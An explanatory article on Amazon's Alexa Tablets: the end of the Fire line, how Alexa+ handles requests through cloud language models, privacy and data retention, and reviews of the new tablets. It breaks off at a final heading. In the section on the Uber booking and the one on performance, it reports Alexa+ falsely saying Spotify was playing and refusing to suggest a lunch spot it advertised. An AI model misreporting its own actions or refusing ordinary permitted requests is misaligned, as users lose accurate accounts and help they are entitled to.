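Jonnalagadda compares Amazon's bundling of Alexa+ to Google putting Gemini into everything it makes, and thinks Alexa+ may be the better choice for controlling a smart home. The comparison is reasonable, but Alexa Tablet owners who dislike Alexa can choose from everything on Google Play, while Fire tablet owners had few alternatives in Amazon's store.

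### What happens to Fire tablets

Amazon is ending the Fire line. On 13 October, Nicolas reported that Amazon would release no more tablets under the Fire name and expected to sell its remaining stock within weeks. The Fire models that Amazon still listed in November were therefore probably the last of that stock. The children's tablets have moved to the Amazon Kids brand.

On launch day, an Amazon spokeswoman told Reuters that the tablets people already owned would continue to work, but she did not yet say whether the company would keep maintaining Fire OS or its app store, according to KSL. That left room for doubt, since Amazon had stopped supporting older Kindles earlier in the year because of the cost of maintaining their software.

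According to Nicolas's report, Amazon promises at least four years of support from the date it last shipped a device. If Amazon stops shipping a model at the end of 2026, support would last until at least the end of 2030. Owners of a model discontinued years ago may have little of that period left.

The promise is less reassuring about apps. Amazon can keep repairing Fire OS, but it can't make other companies update the Fire versions of their apps, and they have less reason to now that no new Fire tablets are coming. Amazon has made no comparable public commitment on how long the Appstore will stay open for tablets, and it closed the store on other manufacturers' Android devices in August 2025.

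People who switch to an Alexa Tablet will probably have to pay again for many apps they bought from Amazon, because Google Play has no record of those purchases. A commenter on Nicolas's article asked about this because he had bought several apps, including an expensive dictionary. Subscriptions are easier to move if the customer has an account with the app's developer, as with Netflix.

The future of Vega OS on tablets is less clear. Reuters reported in 2025 that Amazon planned some cheaper Vega tablets, although all its tablets would eventually run a version of Android. Amazon hasn't announced a Vega tablet since. It may have dropped the idea, or it may still want a tablet cheaper than the Alexa Tablet 8. A Vega tablet would have an even harder time getting apps than the Fire tablets did, because Vega isn't Android and developers couldn't simply adapt their existing Android apps.

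### Updates for the new tablets

The Alexa Tablets will get updates for at least four years after Amazon stops selling them, and an upgrade to Android 17 in 2027, according to SecurityDog. Because the four years start when sales end, people who buy early will get updates for longer. If Amazon sold the 12 Pro until October 2029, someone who bought it at launch would get at least seven years of updates, and someone who bought it on the last day would get at least four.

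Judging by the first models, Amazon has also become quicker to adopt new versions of Android. The Fire Max 11 came out in 2023 with a system derived from Android 11, which Google had released in 2020. The Alexa Tablets came with Android 16, which was 16 months old. Ubrani told Reuters that customers had always worried about missing the latest versions, and one promised upgrade won't entirely remove that worry. Four years of updates could mean four years of new Android versions, or one new version followed by security fixes. Android 17 is the only upgrade with a reported date.

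## How does Alexa+ work, and what does it do on a tablet?

Alexa+ runs almost entirely on Amazon's servers. A large language model there interprets the request, chooses a service that can carry it out and writes the reply, while the tablet mostly records sound and shows the results. Alexa+ therefore works much the same on a tablet as on an Echo speaker. The main addition is that it can read what is on the screen.

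### How the older Alexa handled a request

After a voice assistant records a command, it has to match it to an action, as Reid explains in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent* (2025). The older Alexa did this with categories, called intents, that engineers had written in advance.

When someone said "set a timer for ten minutes", one program turned the recording into text. Another matched the text to the intent for setting a timer, one of the kinds of request it could recognize, and picked out the one detail that intent needed, the length of time. Ordinary code then started the timer, and Alexa spoke a prepared sentence with "ten minutes" filled in.

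Other companies could add their own intents through skills, which are small voice apps for Alexa. The developer listed phrases that people might say and wrote code for each intent. Customers had to remember a set phrase to open the skill.

This method was predictable, because a recognised command ran the same code every time. It failed when people worded a request in a way nobody had anticipated. For example, a complaint that the living room was too dark for reading matched no command on the list, though a person in the room would have turned on a lamp.

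### What the language model changes

A language model can interpret a request without matching it to a list of phrases. It receives the text of the request along with context such as the earlier conversation, things the customer has asked Alexa to remember, and descriptions of the services it can use. It can then generate either a reply to the customer or an instruction to another program, for example to fetch tomorrow's forecast for Leeds. The program sends its result back to the model, which can generate an answer, a question or another instruction.

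Amazon groups these services into "Experts", each of which combines the connections and instructions for one kind of task, such as controlling a smart home. TechRadar's *7 genuinely useful Alexa+ features* mentions the term when discussing news alerts.

Alexa+ can use the web to deal with businesses that have no direct connection to it, according to *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For example, it can find and book a local repair service for a broken appliance. This is harder to do reliably than using a direct connection, because web pages change and are designed for people.

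### Booking a ride, step by step

Jason Del Rey of Fortune tried Alexa+ in the summer of 2025, when it was still in early access, and used it to order an Uber by voice. In *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* (2025), he writes that ordering worked seamlessly once he had given Alexa+ access to his Uber account.

The steps below combine Amazon's description of how it handles audio with the usual way of connecting a language model to outside services:

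1. The customer says, "Alexa, get me a ride to the station." The tablet recognises the sound of the wake word and starts streaming audio to Amazon, including a fraction of a second from before the word.
2. Amazon's servers check for the wake word again with a more powerful system. If they don't find it, they stop processing the audio and end the stream.
3. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript.
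4. The language model works out from the transcript that the customer wants a car, from here to the station, now. If the town has two stations, it should ask which one.
5. The model chooses Uber and writes a request for a price in the format that Uber's computers accept. Amazon's software sends the request, using the permission that the customer gave when linking the accounts.
6. Uber returns a price and a waiting time, and Alexa+ reads them out and asks whether to book.
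7. The customer agrees. Amazon's software sends the booking, Uber confirms it, and Alexa+ says when the car will arrive.

The action and the spoken report are separate steps, so the report can be wrong. Alexa+ told Del Rey that Spotify was playing when it wasn't. An Amazon spokesperson suggested changing the default device for Spotify in the Alexa app, so a setting may have caused the playback problem.

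The assistant's abilities also depend on which companies Amazon has signed up. Del Rey asked for a table at a sushi restaurant that didn't use OpenTable, which was then the only reservation service working with Alexa+. Alexa+ gave him the restaurant's phone number instead.

### Setting up a smart-home routine

A routine is a set of actions that Alexa carries out at a certain time or after a certain event. In his interview with Del Rey, Panay gave the example of telling Alexa, in one spoken sentence, to start dimming the lights at 8:30 every night and then lock the doors. He said setting this up in the Alexa app would have taken at least a dozen and a half steps.

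For this request, the model has to produce a rule rather than a single action. The rule must specify, in the right order, a time, how often to repeat, which lights to dim and how, and which doors to lock. Ordinary software can then run the rule every night without using the model again. That should make routines dependable once they exist, but if the model misunderstood the request and left out the back door, the mistake would recur every night until somebody noticed.

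Amazon says customers can also combine lights, music and a weather forecast in one routine without opening the app.

### Which models it uses, and where they run

Alexa+ uses Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude models, which run on Bedrock, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ — here's everything you need to know*. Bedrock is Amazon's cloud service for using AI models from several suppliers, and replacing one model with another on it is fairly easy. Amazon can change which versions of Nova and Claude Alexa+ uses without updating the tablet, so readers can infer little from those names about how capable Alexa+ is at any given time.

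The models run in Amazon's data centres, where Amazon also makes the transcript of each request. The device itself listens for the wake word.

Some Echo devices do a little more. The Echo Dot that Amazon released in October 2026 has a chip that helps it detect when somebody is talking to it and filter out background noise. Some Echo models can also turn compatible lights and plugs on and off when the internet is down, though they send Amazon the recording once the connection returns.

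Alexa Tablets don't run the large models that write Alexa+'s answers, so a tablet without an internet connection should be unable to use Alexa+ for most things. For the same reason, the Tablet 8's slow processor shouldn't make the assistant's answers any worse than on the 12 Pro.

### What Alexa+ does on the tablets

**Home screen.** Alexa+ probably adds to the personalised home screen mainly by letting the user ask follow-up questions about what's on it. Keith presents the home screen as part of Alexa+, but its weather and photos don't obviously need a language model, and Fire tablets recommended things to watch and read long before Alexa+ existed.

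Live sessions are hands-free conversations that resemble Follow Up Mode, which lets Echo users continue without repeating the wake word. Amazon admits that Follow Up Mode sometimes goes wrong. After answering a question, Alexa may treat a remark meant for someone else in the room as another request. Live sessions could have the same problem, especially when several people are using a tablet together.

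Herrera (2026) reports in *Amazon launches premium Alexa tablets to take on Apple and Samsung* that Alexa can read what is on the screen to help with tasks. This could save users from having to describe what they are looking at. For example, they could ask Alexa to add the ingredients from a recipe in the browser to a shopping list, or to summarize a long email they have open.

When a user opens the default assistant, Android can already give it the text in the current window and a screenshot. The user can turn off either in the settings, and an app can block screenshots of its own windows, as many banking and video apps do. Amazon may use this Android feature or a system of its own. If it uses Android's, choosing another default assistant, such as Gemini, would probably stop Alexa from reading the screen this way.

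**Acting in other apps.** Herrera describes Alexa+ helping with what is on the screen, but that doesn't mean it can press buttons or fill in forms in any app from Google Play. It books rides by connecting directly to Uber's servers, without needing the Uber app on the tablet. Alexa+ may therefore be able to read an app it has no such connection to, but not operate it.

**Tasks from other Alexa devices.** Alexa+ can control a smart home from the tablet. Amazon says that on Alexa devices generally, it can also summarise the day from a linked calendar and follow standing instructions, such as always leaving 30 minutes free before a yoga class. It can draft and send messages through a linked email account. Users can start a conversation in a browser and continue it in the phone app or on an Echo, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ at your fingertips*.

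Amazon presented the home screen, live sessions and screen reading as launch features. Tom's Guide reviewed the 12 Pro in late October and called its Alexa+ integration strong, so at least the assistant itself was there at launch. The broader promise that Alexa+ will get things done depends on its connections to other companies. Panay told Del Rey in 2025 that more partnerships were coming but wouldn't name any.

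### Who can use it

Prime covers Alexa+ on tablets, on Echo devices, in the app and on the web, according to Hively's (2026) *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. Alexa+ is also available as a separate subscription, which Amazon's *General Questions about Alexa+* calls the Standard plan.

For everyone else, free access to Alexa+ depends on the device. In May 2026, Amazon's limited free version wasn't available on Echo or Fire TV devices. Amazon has since made Alexa+ free on compatible Fire TV devices, according to its page about the assistant.

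| | With Prime or the Standard plan | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Echo devices | Alexa+ on compatible models | The older Alexa |
| Compatible Fire TV devices | Alexa+ | Alexa+ |
| Alexa app and website | Alexa+ | A limited version |
| Alexa Tablets | Alexa+ | The limited version through the app or website; unclear for the built-in assistant |

The last entry matters to anyone who doesn't have Prime and buys an Alexa Tablet. The May rules predate the tablets and don't make clear whether the "Ask Alexa" button would open the free chat, the older Alexa or an offer to subscribe. Owners can at least open the website in a browser.

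Alexa+ also requires an Amazon account in practice, because Amazon links both Prime and a person's request history to the account. Schwuchow found that the 12 Pro works without one, so an owner can use it as an ordinary Android tablet without Alexa+.

### When the tablet listens

Amazon's most detailed explanation of how Alexa listens covers Fire tablets and is older than the Alexa Tablets. The new tablets probably work similarly, but some controls may be in different places.

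A Fire tablet with hands-free Alexa listens for the wake word all the time, although some models stop when the screen is off and the tablet isn't charging. It compares sounds with the wake word's pattern. Amazon says the tablet doesn't store or send audio until it finds a match or the user presses a button. A blue line at the bottom of the screen then shows that audio is going to Amazon.

The tablet can activate Alexa by accident. Amazon says this might happen when someone says the name "Alex" or when somebody on television says "Alexa". The second check in the cloud is meant to catch these cases, but the tablet has already sent some audio by then. The owner can find and delete these recordings in the Alexa history.

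People who don't want this can turn off hands-free listening and use the button instead. On a Fire tablet, they can turn it off by holding both volume buttons for three seconds. The Alexa Tablets should also have Android's switch for turning off the microphone in every app, since Amazon says it isn't removing Android's regular functions.

### What Amazon keeps

Customers can choose how long Amazon stores their requests:

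| Setting | Voice recordings | Transcripts and typed requests |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic deletion | Amazon keeps them until the customer deletes them | Amazon keeps them until the customer deletes them |
| Automatic deletion | Amazon deletes them 3 or 18 months after the last request in a conversation | The same |
| Don't save recordings | Amazon deletes them after processing the request | Amazon deletes them 30 days after the last request in a conversation |

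Even with the strictest setting, Amazon keeps a transcript of the conversation for a month. Amazon also deletes the customer's voice ID, so Alexa can no longer use it to tell members of a household apart.

After a customer deletes the history, Amazon may still keep records of what Alexa did, the products the customer searched for and any documents the customer shared. It may also keep using any systems it has already improved with the data.

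When a customer shares a file with Alexa+, Amazon extracts its text or describes its images and stores the result in the cloud. If the customer deletes the file, Amazon may still keep the extracted text, the descriptions or a summary.

These rules cover files that people deliberately share. Amazon hasn't clearly said whether it treats the contents of a tablet's screen the same way, which is probably the biggest open privacy question about the new tablets. A screen can show a medical letter or another person's private messages, and someone who asks for help with one part of the page may not think about the rest. Until Amazon explains how long it keeps such material, it is sensible to assume that anything on the screen during a request could reach its servers.

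Panay told Herrera that Amazon designed the tablets with families that share a single screen in mind. But Amazon warns that anyone who uses a customer's Alexa devices may be able to access notes the customer has asked Alexa+ to remember.

### What other companies receive

Alexa+ has to share some information with outside services, such as a pickup location so that Uber can send a car. The *Alexa Terms of Use* allow Amazon to exchange "related information" with an outside service, including transcripts of requests. Skill developers don't receive voice recordings or, by default, the customer's name or email address.

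With Alexa+, the shared information can also come from earlier conversations. In Amazon's example, a customer asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and Alexa may tell the service that the customer has been discussing beaches and snorkelling gear, so that the songs suit the trip. Many people won't expect Alexa to share details from those conversations with a music company.

### The option that Amazon removed in 2025

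On 28 March 2025, Amazon removed the "Do not send voice recordings" setting. Since then, every Alexa device has sent its recordings to the cloud. The setting had existed only on some high-end Echo models, and The Independent reports that about 0.03% of Echo users had turned it on. Fire tablets never had it, so people moving from a Fire tablet to an Alexa Tablet don't lose this protection.

The setting offered less privacy than its name might suggest. According to SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device*, the Echo turned speech into text, encrypted the text and sent it to Amazon. Amazon therefore still received the words of a request, but not the sound of the person's voice or anything audible in the background, such as a child or a television.

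The difference matters, though, because a voice recording can identify a person and hint at their age or mood. Customers can still tell Amazon to delete each recording after processing, but they have to trust Amazon to do so, whereas the old setting kept the recording from leaving the house.

### Objections and Amazon's replies

Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* (2025) objected that even people who didn't want Alexa+ seemed to have little choice about the change. Amazon replied that it was focusing on the privacy controls that customers use most and that work well with generative AI in the cloud.

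Few people used the option, which supports the first part of Amazon's reply but doesn't explain why Amazon had to take it away from them. The second part is stronger for Alexa+ than for the older Alexa, because the large models have to run on servers. But the old setting shows that an Echo could transcribe speech itself and send only the text. Amazon may have wanted the audio because cloud recognition is more accurate or because the audio is useful for training, or it may have wanted to avoid maintaining a second system for very few people.

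Critics also object to people listening to Alexa recordings. Popular Science cites a Bloomberg report that some Amazon employees were listening to around 1,000 clips per shift to help train Alexa. Amazon says that people review an "extremely small sample" of interactions, for example to check whether Alexa heard Boston when the customer said Austin. It also says that customers can manage how Amazon uses their recordings. The two accounts of human review can both be true, because Alexa handles so many interactions that even a tiny share includes many recordings.

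Advertising is another concern. WashU, the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, cites Iqbal's research on how Amazon infers people's interests from their use of smart speakers and then shows them targeted advertisements. Amazon itself gives the example of a customer who asks Alexa for paper towels and then sees advertisements for cleaning products. Customers can turn off interest-based advertising on Alexa, but they will still see other advertisements, and the setting doesn't cover Amazon's other apps.

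### Children

Amazon requires a parent's permission before a child can use its children's version of Alexa. This version filters answers, turns off voice purchases and allows calls only to the household, contacts the parent has chosen and, in some homes, emergency numbers. Parents can look at the child's activity and delete recordings.

Amazon keeps children's recordings and transcripts so that parents can review them, but it also uses them to train its models. It says it doesn't sell children's personal information. In 2023 it agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them.

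If a parent relies on voice ID on a shared Echo device and Alexa doesn't recognise the child's voice, the child gets the adult version without parental controls. Parents can avoid this by turning on Amazon Kids for the whole device.

Fire tablets didn't offer Alexa+ in their children's mode. When Amazon directs families to its new children's tablets, it doesn't say whether a child can talk to Alexa+ on them. A parent who gives a child an ordinary Alexa Tablet without setting up a child's profile should assume the child can use the adult assistant.

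### Purchases

By default, voice purchasing is on and doesn't require a code. In the Alexa app, the customer can require a spoken confirmation code for purchases or turn them off. A spoken code is weak protection in a family because anyone in the room can hear it.

Amazon has stricter rules for children's skills. By default, a parent must approve each voice purchase from Amazon that a child makes through one of these skills, but the parent can remove that requirement.

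Amazon warns that these voice purchasing settings may not apply to skills that take payment directly, using details the customer gave the other company. Amazon's code may therefore not stop an unwanted order through a linked ride or food delivery account, so it's worth checking how that company handles payment before linking one.

Refund rules also differ by type of purchase. Amazon's normal return policy covers physical goods that a customer buys from Amazon by voice. A customer who buys digital content by accident has seven days to ask for a refund. Food ordered through another company's skill comes under that company's policy.

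According to Amazon, a customer using Alexa+ on an Echo Show can ask for a rain jacket that will arrive by Friday and browse pictures and ratings on the screen. The customer can also add a product to the basket and pay later in the Amazon app instead of ordering by voice. This is a safer way to buy anything expensive, because the customer sees the price and the exact product before paying.

### How well it works on Amazon's other devices

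Amazon's latest evidence is about how much people use Alexa, not how often it gets things right. When it announced the new Echo devices in October 2026, Amazon said that customers were talking to Alexa two to three times more and asking it to do more complex things. This suggests that many people find the new version useful or at least interesting, but use could also rise because a conversational assistant invites longer exchanges and because people have to repeat or correct requests. Herrera notes that Amazon hasn't said how many people subscribe to Alexa+. Most users get it with a Prime membership, which they may have bought for other reasons.

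Amazon's demonstrations are even weaker evidence, because the company can choose and rehearse its examples. At its 2025 event, a vice president asked Alexa+ on Fire TV for the scene in *Moneyball* in which Hatteberg hits a home run, and it found the scene, according to Engadget's *Alexa+ at Amazon's 2025 event*.

No independent test from 2026 seems to measure how reliably Alexa+ completes tasks on Echo or Fire TV devices. Del Rey tried Alexa+ on an eight-inch Echo Show more than a year ago, before its general release, so his trial doesn't show how good it is now. He found it "pretty good" and far better at conversation than the older Alexa, but no better than the voice modes of ChatGPT and Perplexity.

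Many of its failures involved simple requests. Besides the trouble with Spotify, Alexa+ once refused to suggest a lunch spot, although the Echo's screen had advertised this feature. When he asked it to speak more slowly, it spent several minutes making its speech faster instead. It did well at finding cheap football tickets but took four minutes, and he wondered whether a phone would have been quicker.

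Amazon has probably fixed some of these faults since then. Del Rey had to say "Alexa" again several times because the assistant mistook a pause for the end of the conversation, and the new Echo Dot's chip is meant to reduce such mistakes. The Alexa Tablets have MediaTek processors instead, so better conversations on the newest Echo wouldn't necessarily mean equally good live sessions on a tablet.

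## How did the tablets and their assistant perform in reviews?

Most reviewers liked the Alexa Tablet 12 Pro, mainly for its metal body, screen and Google Play rather than its assistant. They disagreed about whether it is good value and who should buy it.

Six of the English-language reviews come from two publishers. Static Media's sites published three: Ingraham's *Alexa Tablet 12 Pro review* (2026) on Engadget on 15 October, de Looper's on BGR on 20 October, and Doud's *Alexa Tablet 12 Pro Review* (2026) on SlashGear on 18 November. Future's sites published the other three: Tony Polanco's on Tom's Guide on 25 October, Freeman-Mills's *Amazon Alexa Tablet 12 Pro review* (2026) on T3 on 14 November, and Watson's *The Alexa Tablet 12 Pro knocked the Kindle Fire-shaped chip from my shoulder* (2026) on TechRadar a week later.

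The six reviewers reached different conclusions, so the shared ownership is only a small worry. Tom's Guide, T3 and SlashGear may also earn a commission when readers buy through their links, which is common on review sites but gives them an interest in sales.

Watson used the 12 Pro for two weeks and Doud for about three. Watson's tablet had the Nanomatte glass. The German reviewers Hüber and Schwuchow both tested the most expensive version, which also has that glass and twice the memory of the basic tablet. De Looper describes his as the $500 tablet, which is the price with standard glass. Much of the praise for the screen is therefore for glass that costs $50 more.

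### Hardware and screen

De Looper found that the 12 Pro's body didn't flex or creak, and compared its build quality to that of the iPad Air and Samsung's Galaxy Tab S12. Hüber called the workmanship excellent, and Freeman-Mills liked the slim design. Polanco, who hadn't expected much, said the tablet's hardware was on a par with that of the best iPads.

De Looper also wrote that Amazon had got the feel of a premium tablet right on its first try, but Amazon had already released the aluminium Fire Max 11 in 2023, which Consumer Reports found solid, with little to no flex. The 12 Pro is a big change from Amazon's plastic tablets but a smaller one from the Fire Max 11.

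Polanco found the tablet thin and light enough to hold comfortably for long periods, but de Looper noticed its weight when reading in bed. They may have held it differently, since de Looper had no complaint about using it on a sofa or at a desk.

Reviewers liked the screen even more than the body. Watson called the Nanomatte display gorgeous, and Polanco called the anti-glare option a "huge game-changer". He found the picture bright and colourful, although the screen isn't an OLED, in which each pixel produces its own light and can turn off completely to show black. Hüber measured the screen as brighter than Amazon had promised.

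Freeman-Mills was impressed too, but warned that the Nanomatte glass collects fingerprints. Polanco doesn't include this among his reasons to avoid the tablet. The marks may be visible because oil from the skin fills the tiny pits in the glass, so the touched area scatters less light than the area around it. On smooth glass, fingerprints show mostly when the screen is dark. People who mainly watch films may hardly notice the marks on the tablet, but those who draw or play games will probably have to wipe it often.

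Hüber rated the pen very good, just behind Huawei's, but found the cameras' colours oversaturated. He also noted that the 12 Pro supports DisplayPort, a standard for connecting a monitor.

### Battery life

Amazon promises 16 hours of video on the 12 Pro. Polanco lists "epic battery life" among his reasons to buy the tablet, which fits Amazon's claim but is too vague to confirm the figure.

Amazon promised 14 hours of battery life for the earlier Fire Max 11, but the tablet played films for 18.6 hours in the Consumer Reports lab and video for almost 20 in Expert Reviews' test. Both results exceeded Amazon's figure by roughly a third or more. If Amazon was as cautious this time, 16 hours of video should be easy to reach at moderate brightness.

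Amazon's claimed 16 hours is less than the Fire Max 11 achieved in either test, so the claim alone doesn't show that battery life has improved. For a fair comparison, both tablets would need to play the same video at the same brightness.

Playing video is also one of the easier tasks for a tablet, because a dedicated part of the processor decodes it efficiently. In the Consumer Reports tests, the Fire Max 11 lasted 13.3 hours when browsing the web, 28% less than when playing films. If the 12 Pro's battery life drops by the same share, Amazon's figure of 16 hours for video would mean about 11.5 hours of browsing. This is a rough estimate, since the two tablets have different screens and processors.

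Charging was a weakness of the older Fire Max 11. After half an hour of charging from empty, it ran for 2.2 hours, less than most tablets Consumer Reports had tested. The 12 Pro accepts up to 27 watts, so half an hour at full power would fill at most about two fifths of its battery, enough for about six hours of video by Amazon's figure. The real result will be lower because some energy is lost as heat.

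### Speed

Amazon also claims nearly three times the processing speed of its earlier tablets. Polanco found the 12 Pro's performance strong, Hüber rated its processor as upper mid-range, and Cipriani (2026), in *Amazon Came for the iPad With the Alexa Tablet Pro 12*, refers to the new line's "premium performance". These judgements don't test Amazon's claim because they compare the tablet with current tablets, not with older Fire models.

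The claim is believable for work that keeps every core busy, such as exporting an edited video, because the Fire Max 11 had only two fast cores and the 12 Pro has eight. Opening a web page depends more on the speed of a single core, so the improvement for that task is probably well below threefold.

It also matters which Fire tablet Amazon means, because tripling the speed of a cheap Fire HD 8 would be a much smaller achievement than tripling that of the Fire Max 11. Doud remembers the Fire line's hardware as decent but underpowered, whereas Expert Reviews praised the Fire Max 11's performance.

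Hüber and Schwuchow tested the version with 16 GB of memory, so the cheaper ones may feel slower with many apps open.

### Android apps on a large screen

Doud says Google Play makes a "night and day" difference. He used to call Amazon's tablets "Netflix boxes", but thinks the new ones finally deserve attention from people who want to do more than read and watch films. He says the change may matter less to people who rely on Microsoft's software, which Fire tablets already had. Freeman-Mills lists the absence of Fire OS as a reason to buy the 12 Pro. The headline of Moosdorf's *Amazon Alexa Tablet 12 Pro im Test* (2026), on the German site Hardwareluxx, calls the tablet a great liberation.

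Ingraham wrote that Android apps "still aren't great on a big screen", a problem that Google Play can't solve. Many developers design mainly for phones, where a single column fills the display. On a 12-inch screen held sideways, that column may stretch until the lines are too long to read comfortably, or sit in the middle with empty space on both sides. A good tablet version of an email app would use the space to show the inbox next to the open message, but the developer has to design and test this second layout.

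Android 16 helps a little by making apps written for that version fill their windows on large screens, even if the developer had restricted them to an upright, phone-shaped area. Developers can opt out, and games are exempt. The change can remove the empty borders, but it doesn't rearrange an app's contents, such as an inbox, to suit the larger screen.

Users can partly avoid this by putting two apps side by side. Half of the 12 Pro's screen is about five inches wide, which suits a phone layout better than the full ten inches, though it is still much wider than a phone. The problem should also be milder on the Tablet 8's smaller screen.

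Doud's and Ingraham's views are compatible, since an owner can now install nearly any Android app, but some of those apps will look as awkward as they do on a Samsung tablet. Polanco separately complains that Android "isn't always a reliable OS". This criticism is new for Amazon's tablets only in that it now applies to Google's version of Android.

### Alexa+ in use

Amazon named the tablets after its assistant, but several reviewers barely mention it in their conclusions. Freeman-Mills leaves Alexa+ out of T3's short verdict and his reasons to buy or avoid the tablet. Doud treats Google Play as the key difference from the Fire line.

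Polanco gives the assistant more credit, calling its integration strong and saying it adds something for people who already use Alexa. But he also lists it as a reason to avoid the tablet, because it "isn't for everyone", and according to the title of his review, it was the hardware that won him over. Schwuchow found that the tablet promotes Alexa+ without forcing anyone to use it, so the assistant is only a mild drawback for people who don't want it.

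These opinions are little evidence of how well Alexa+ works. A strongly integrated assistant is easy to reach and connects well with the rest of the tablet, but it can still book the wrong restaurant table or misread a page. To measure its accuracy, a reviewer would have to give it the same set of tasks several times and count the failures.

Availability may also differ by country. In Hüber's German review, a heading states that Alexa+ with screen analysis "kommt aufs Tablet", which could mean that the feature comes with the tablet or that it will arrive later. German buyers should check that it is available before buying the tablet for it.

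### Value

Ingraham called the 12 Pro a great value, Doud found the price attractive, and Hüber wrote that Amazon's new line offers good technology at a fair price. Freeman-Mills, however, objected to a high price for not much storage and said the accessories were "separate – and necessary", though T3 still gave the tablet its Recommends award.

Much of this disagreement comes from what the reviewers compared the 12 Pro with. Freeman-Mills compared it with the old Fire HD tablets, which make any $500 tablet look expensive. De Looper treats it as a real competitor to the iPad, which makes the price look normal. De Looper's comparison is fairer to the hardware, but Freeman-Mills's is closer to the choice many of Amazon's existing customers face.

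Polanco disagrees with Freeman-Mills about the accessories. He considers them expensive but optional, and thinks the tablet alone is a solid choice for watching videos and reading books. He is right about those uses, but anyone who wants to write long documents will need some kind of keyboard. In Germany, a set with the tablet, pen and keyboard cost €805 when Hüber reviewed it.

Polanco recommends the 12 Pro mainly for videos and books, which people already used Fire tablets for, but Doud's main point is that the new tablets are good for more than that. If Polanco is right about the best use, many buyers could save money by choosing a cheaper tablet.

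Watson's doubt is the most basic, because she calls the 12 Pro a stellar all-rounder but thinks it needs "a clearer reason to be". She isn't sure who it is for apart from people who really like Amazon's services. Google Play makes this question harder for Amazon, because the tablet now runs the same apps as its rivals and stands out mainly through its glass, its Kindle features and Alexa+. Only the glass appeals equally to people who aren't Amazon customers. Polanco would probably answer that good hardware is reason enough, and he may be right for someone who wants a matte screen at this price.

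### The two smaller tablets

The results for the 12 Pro are a poor guide to the speed of the Tablet 8 and Tablet 11, which have an older and much weaker processor. Both have the same number of each type of core as the Fire Max 11, so if Amazon's claim of nearly triple the speed is relative to that tablet, it can't apply to them. Jonnalagadda expects both to last a day comfortably on a charge, though this is an opinion rather than a test result.

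De Looper reviewed two of the tablets for BGR in November. *Alexa Tablet 8 Review* (2026) calls the smallest great value for basic tasks, and *Alexa Tablet 11 Review* (2026) calls the middle one the line's new "sweet spot".

He considered the Tablet 8's metal body a huge step up from the plastic Fire tablets, and the tablet's size suits reading with one hand. The first compromise he noticed was the screen, which he called "nowhere near what the competition offers". He was also annoyed that the tablet has no fingerprint sensor, so the owner has to unlock it with a PIN. The missing sensor may also be a nuisance in banking apps and password managers, many of which normally accept a fingerprint.

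The Tablet 8, which he judged great value, costs at least $100 more than the 2024 Fire HD 8, which cost between $99.99 and $129.99. The new tablet is better value for someone who would otherwise buy a tablet with Google Play than for someone who only wants a cheap screen for films.

The Tablet 11, like the 12 Pro, has a fingerprint sensor in its power button. It weighs 466 grams, which de Looper found light for its size, and he thought its build was very good. He wished Amazon made a keyboard case for it, because he finds 11 inches large enough for laptop-style work. Owners can connect a Bluetooth keyboard instead.

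The Tablet 11 also has an IP52 rating for dust and water resistance. De Looper takes this to mean it should survive light splashes near a kitchen sink, which is slightly generous. The 5 means that the case keeps out most dust, and the 2 means that it withstands water dripping from above while tilted by up to 15 degrees. Protection against splashes from any direction would require a 4. The Tablet 8 has no official rating, so it's safer to keep both tablets away from the sink.

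## Why is Amazon selling dearer tablets in a shrinking market?

Amazon used to sell its devices at or near cost and hoped to profit from what owners bought afterwards. Its devices business lost billions of dollars that way, and Amazon now wants people to pay more for the device itself. Tablet sales are falling steeply, but the shortage of memory chips behind much of that fall has also made cheap tablets harder to sell at a profit.

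### How cheap devices were meant to pay for themselves

A Wall Street Journal investigation, quoted in Pixel Envy's *WSJ*, compares Amazon's strategy for the Echo speaker, released in 2014, to Gillette's practice of selling razors for very little to make money on the blades. Amazon sold Fire tablets on the same principle, to make money on Kindle books, films and purchases from its shop.

Amazon employees called this later spending "downstream impact", according to SmartHouse's *Amazon Has Been Losing Billions For Nearly A Decade Flogging Hardware Devices*. For example, if Amazon makes and delivers a tablet for $100 and sells it for $90, it loses $10. If the owner then buys books and films that earn Amazon $10 a year, Amazon recovers the loss after a year and makes a profit from then on.

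It is hard to decide which purchases to count. If a tablet owner would have bought the same books on a phone, those purchases aren't extra sales, but they still look like a result of the tablet. Teams with unprofitable devices had a reason to count generously, and SmartHouse reports that employees often used downstream impact to defend products with low returns.

Echos, video doorbells and Fire TV sticks tended to cost more to make and sell than their list prices, according to Newser's summary of the investigation. But Echo owners mostly set alarms and checked the weather, which earned Amazon nothing. A former senior employee told the Journal that some at Amazon feared it had hired 10,000 people only to build "a smart timer".

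Most of this evidence is about speakers. People can read, watch and shop on a tablet's screen, so the old model probably worked better for Fire tablets than for Echos. The losses reported in the press cover the whole devices business and don't show whether the tablets made or lost money.

### What Alexa has lost

Alexa has consistently lost money since its release in 2014, according to Reuters in Dunya News' *Amazon shuffles Alexa leadership following high-end tablet release* (2026). The best figures, from internal documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, put the devices business's losses at more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to Slashdot's *Alexa Is in Millions of Households* (2024). That is about $5 billion a year, which fits an earlier Journal report, cited by Fortune (2022), of annual operating losses above $5 billion. The Journal couldn't determine the losses before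 2017 or after 2021.

Employees gave a much higher figure for 2022, claiming that Amazon could lose as much as $10 billion that year on Alexa alone, according to McGraw Hill's *Amazon’s Echo Fails to Live up to Expectations* (2022). This figure deserves less weight because it was a staff projection and is twice the average yearly loss of the entire devices business in the five years before. In November 2022, the New York Times reported that Amazon would cut roughly 10,000 corporate and technology jobs, with the devices division losing the most jobs.

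*Amazon Devices Did Not Fail Due to DSI* (short for "downstream impact"), a reply to the Journal, notes that Kindle and Ring, Amazon's doorbell brand, are profitable. It argues that the newspaper missed a more strategic reason for the spending, a bet that voice would become a computing platform. That bet would explain why Amazon tolerated the losses for so long, but it is a poor argument for the Alexa Tablets, because Amazon has adopted Google's platform for them.

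### What Alexa+ costs and how it could pay

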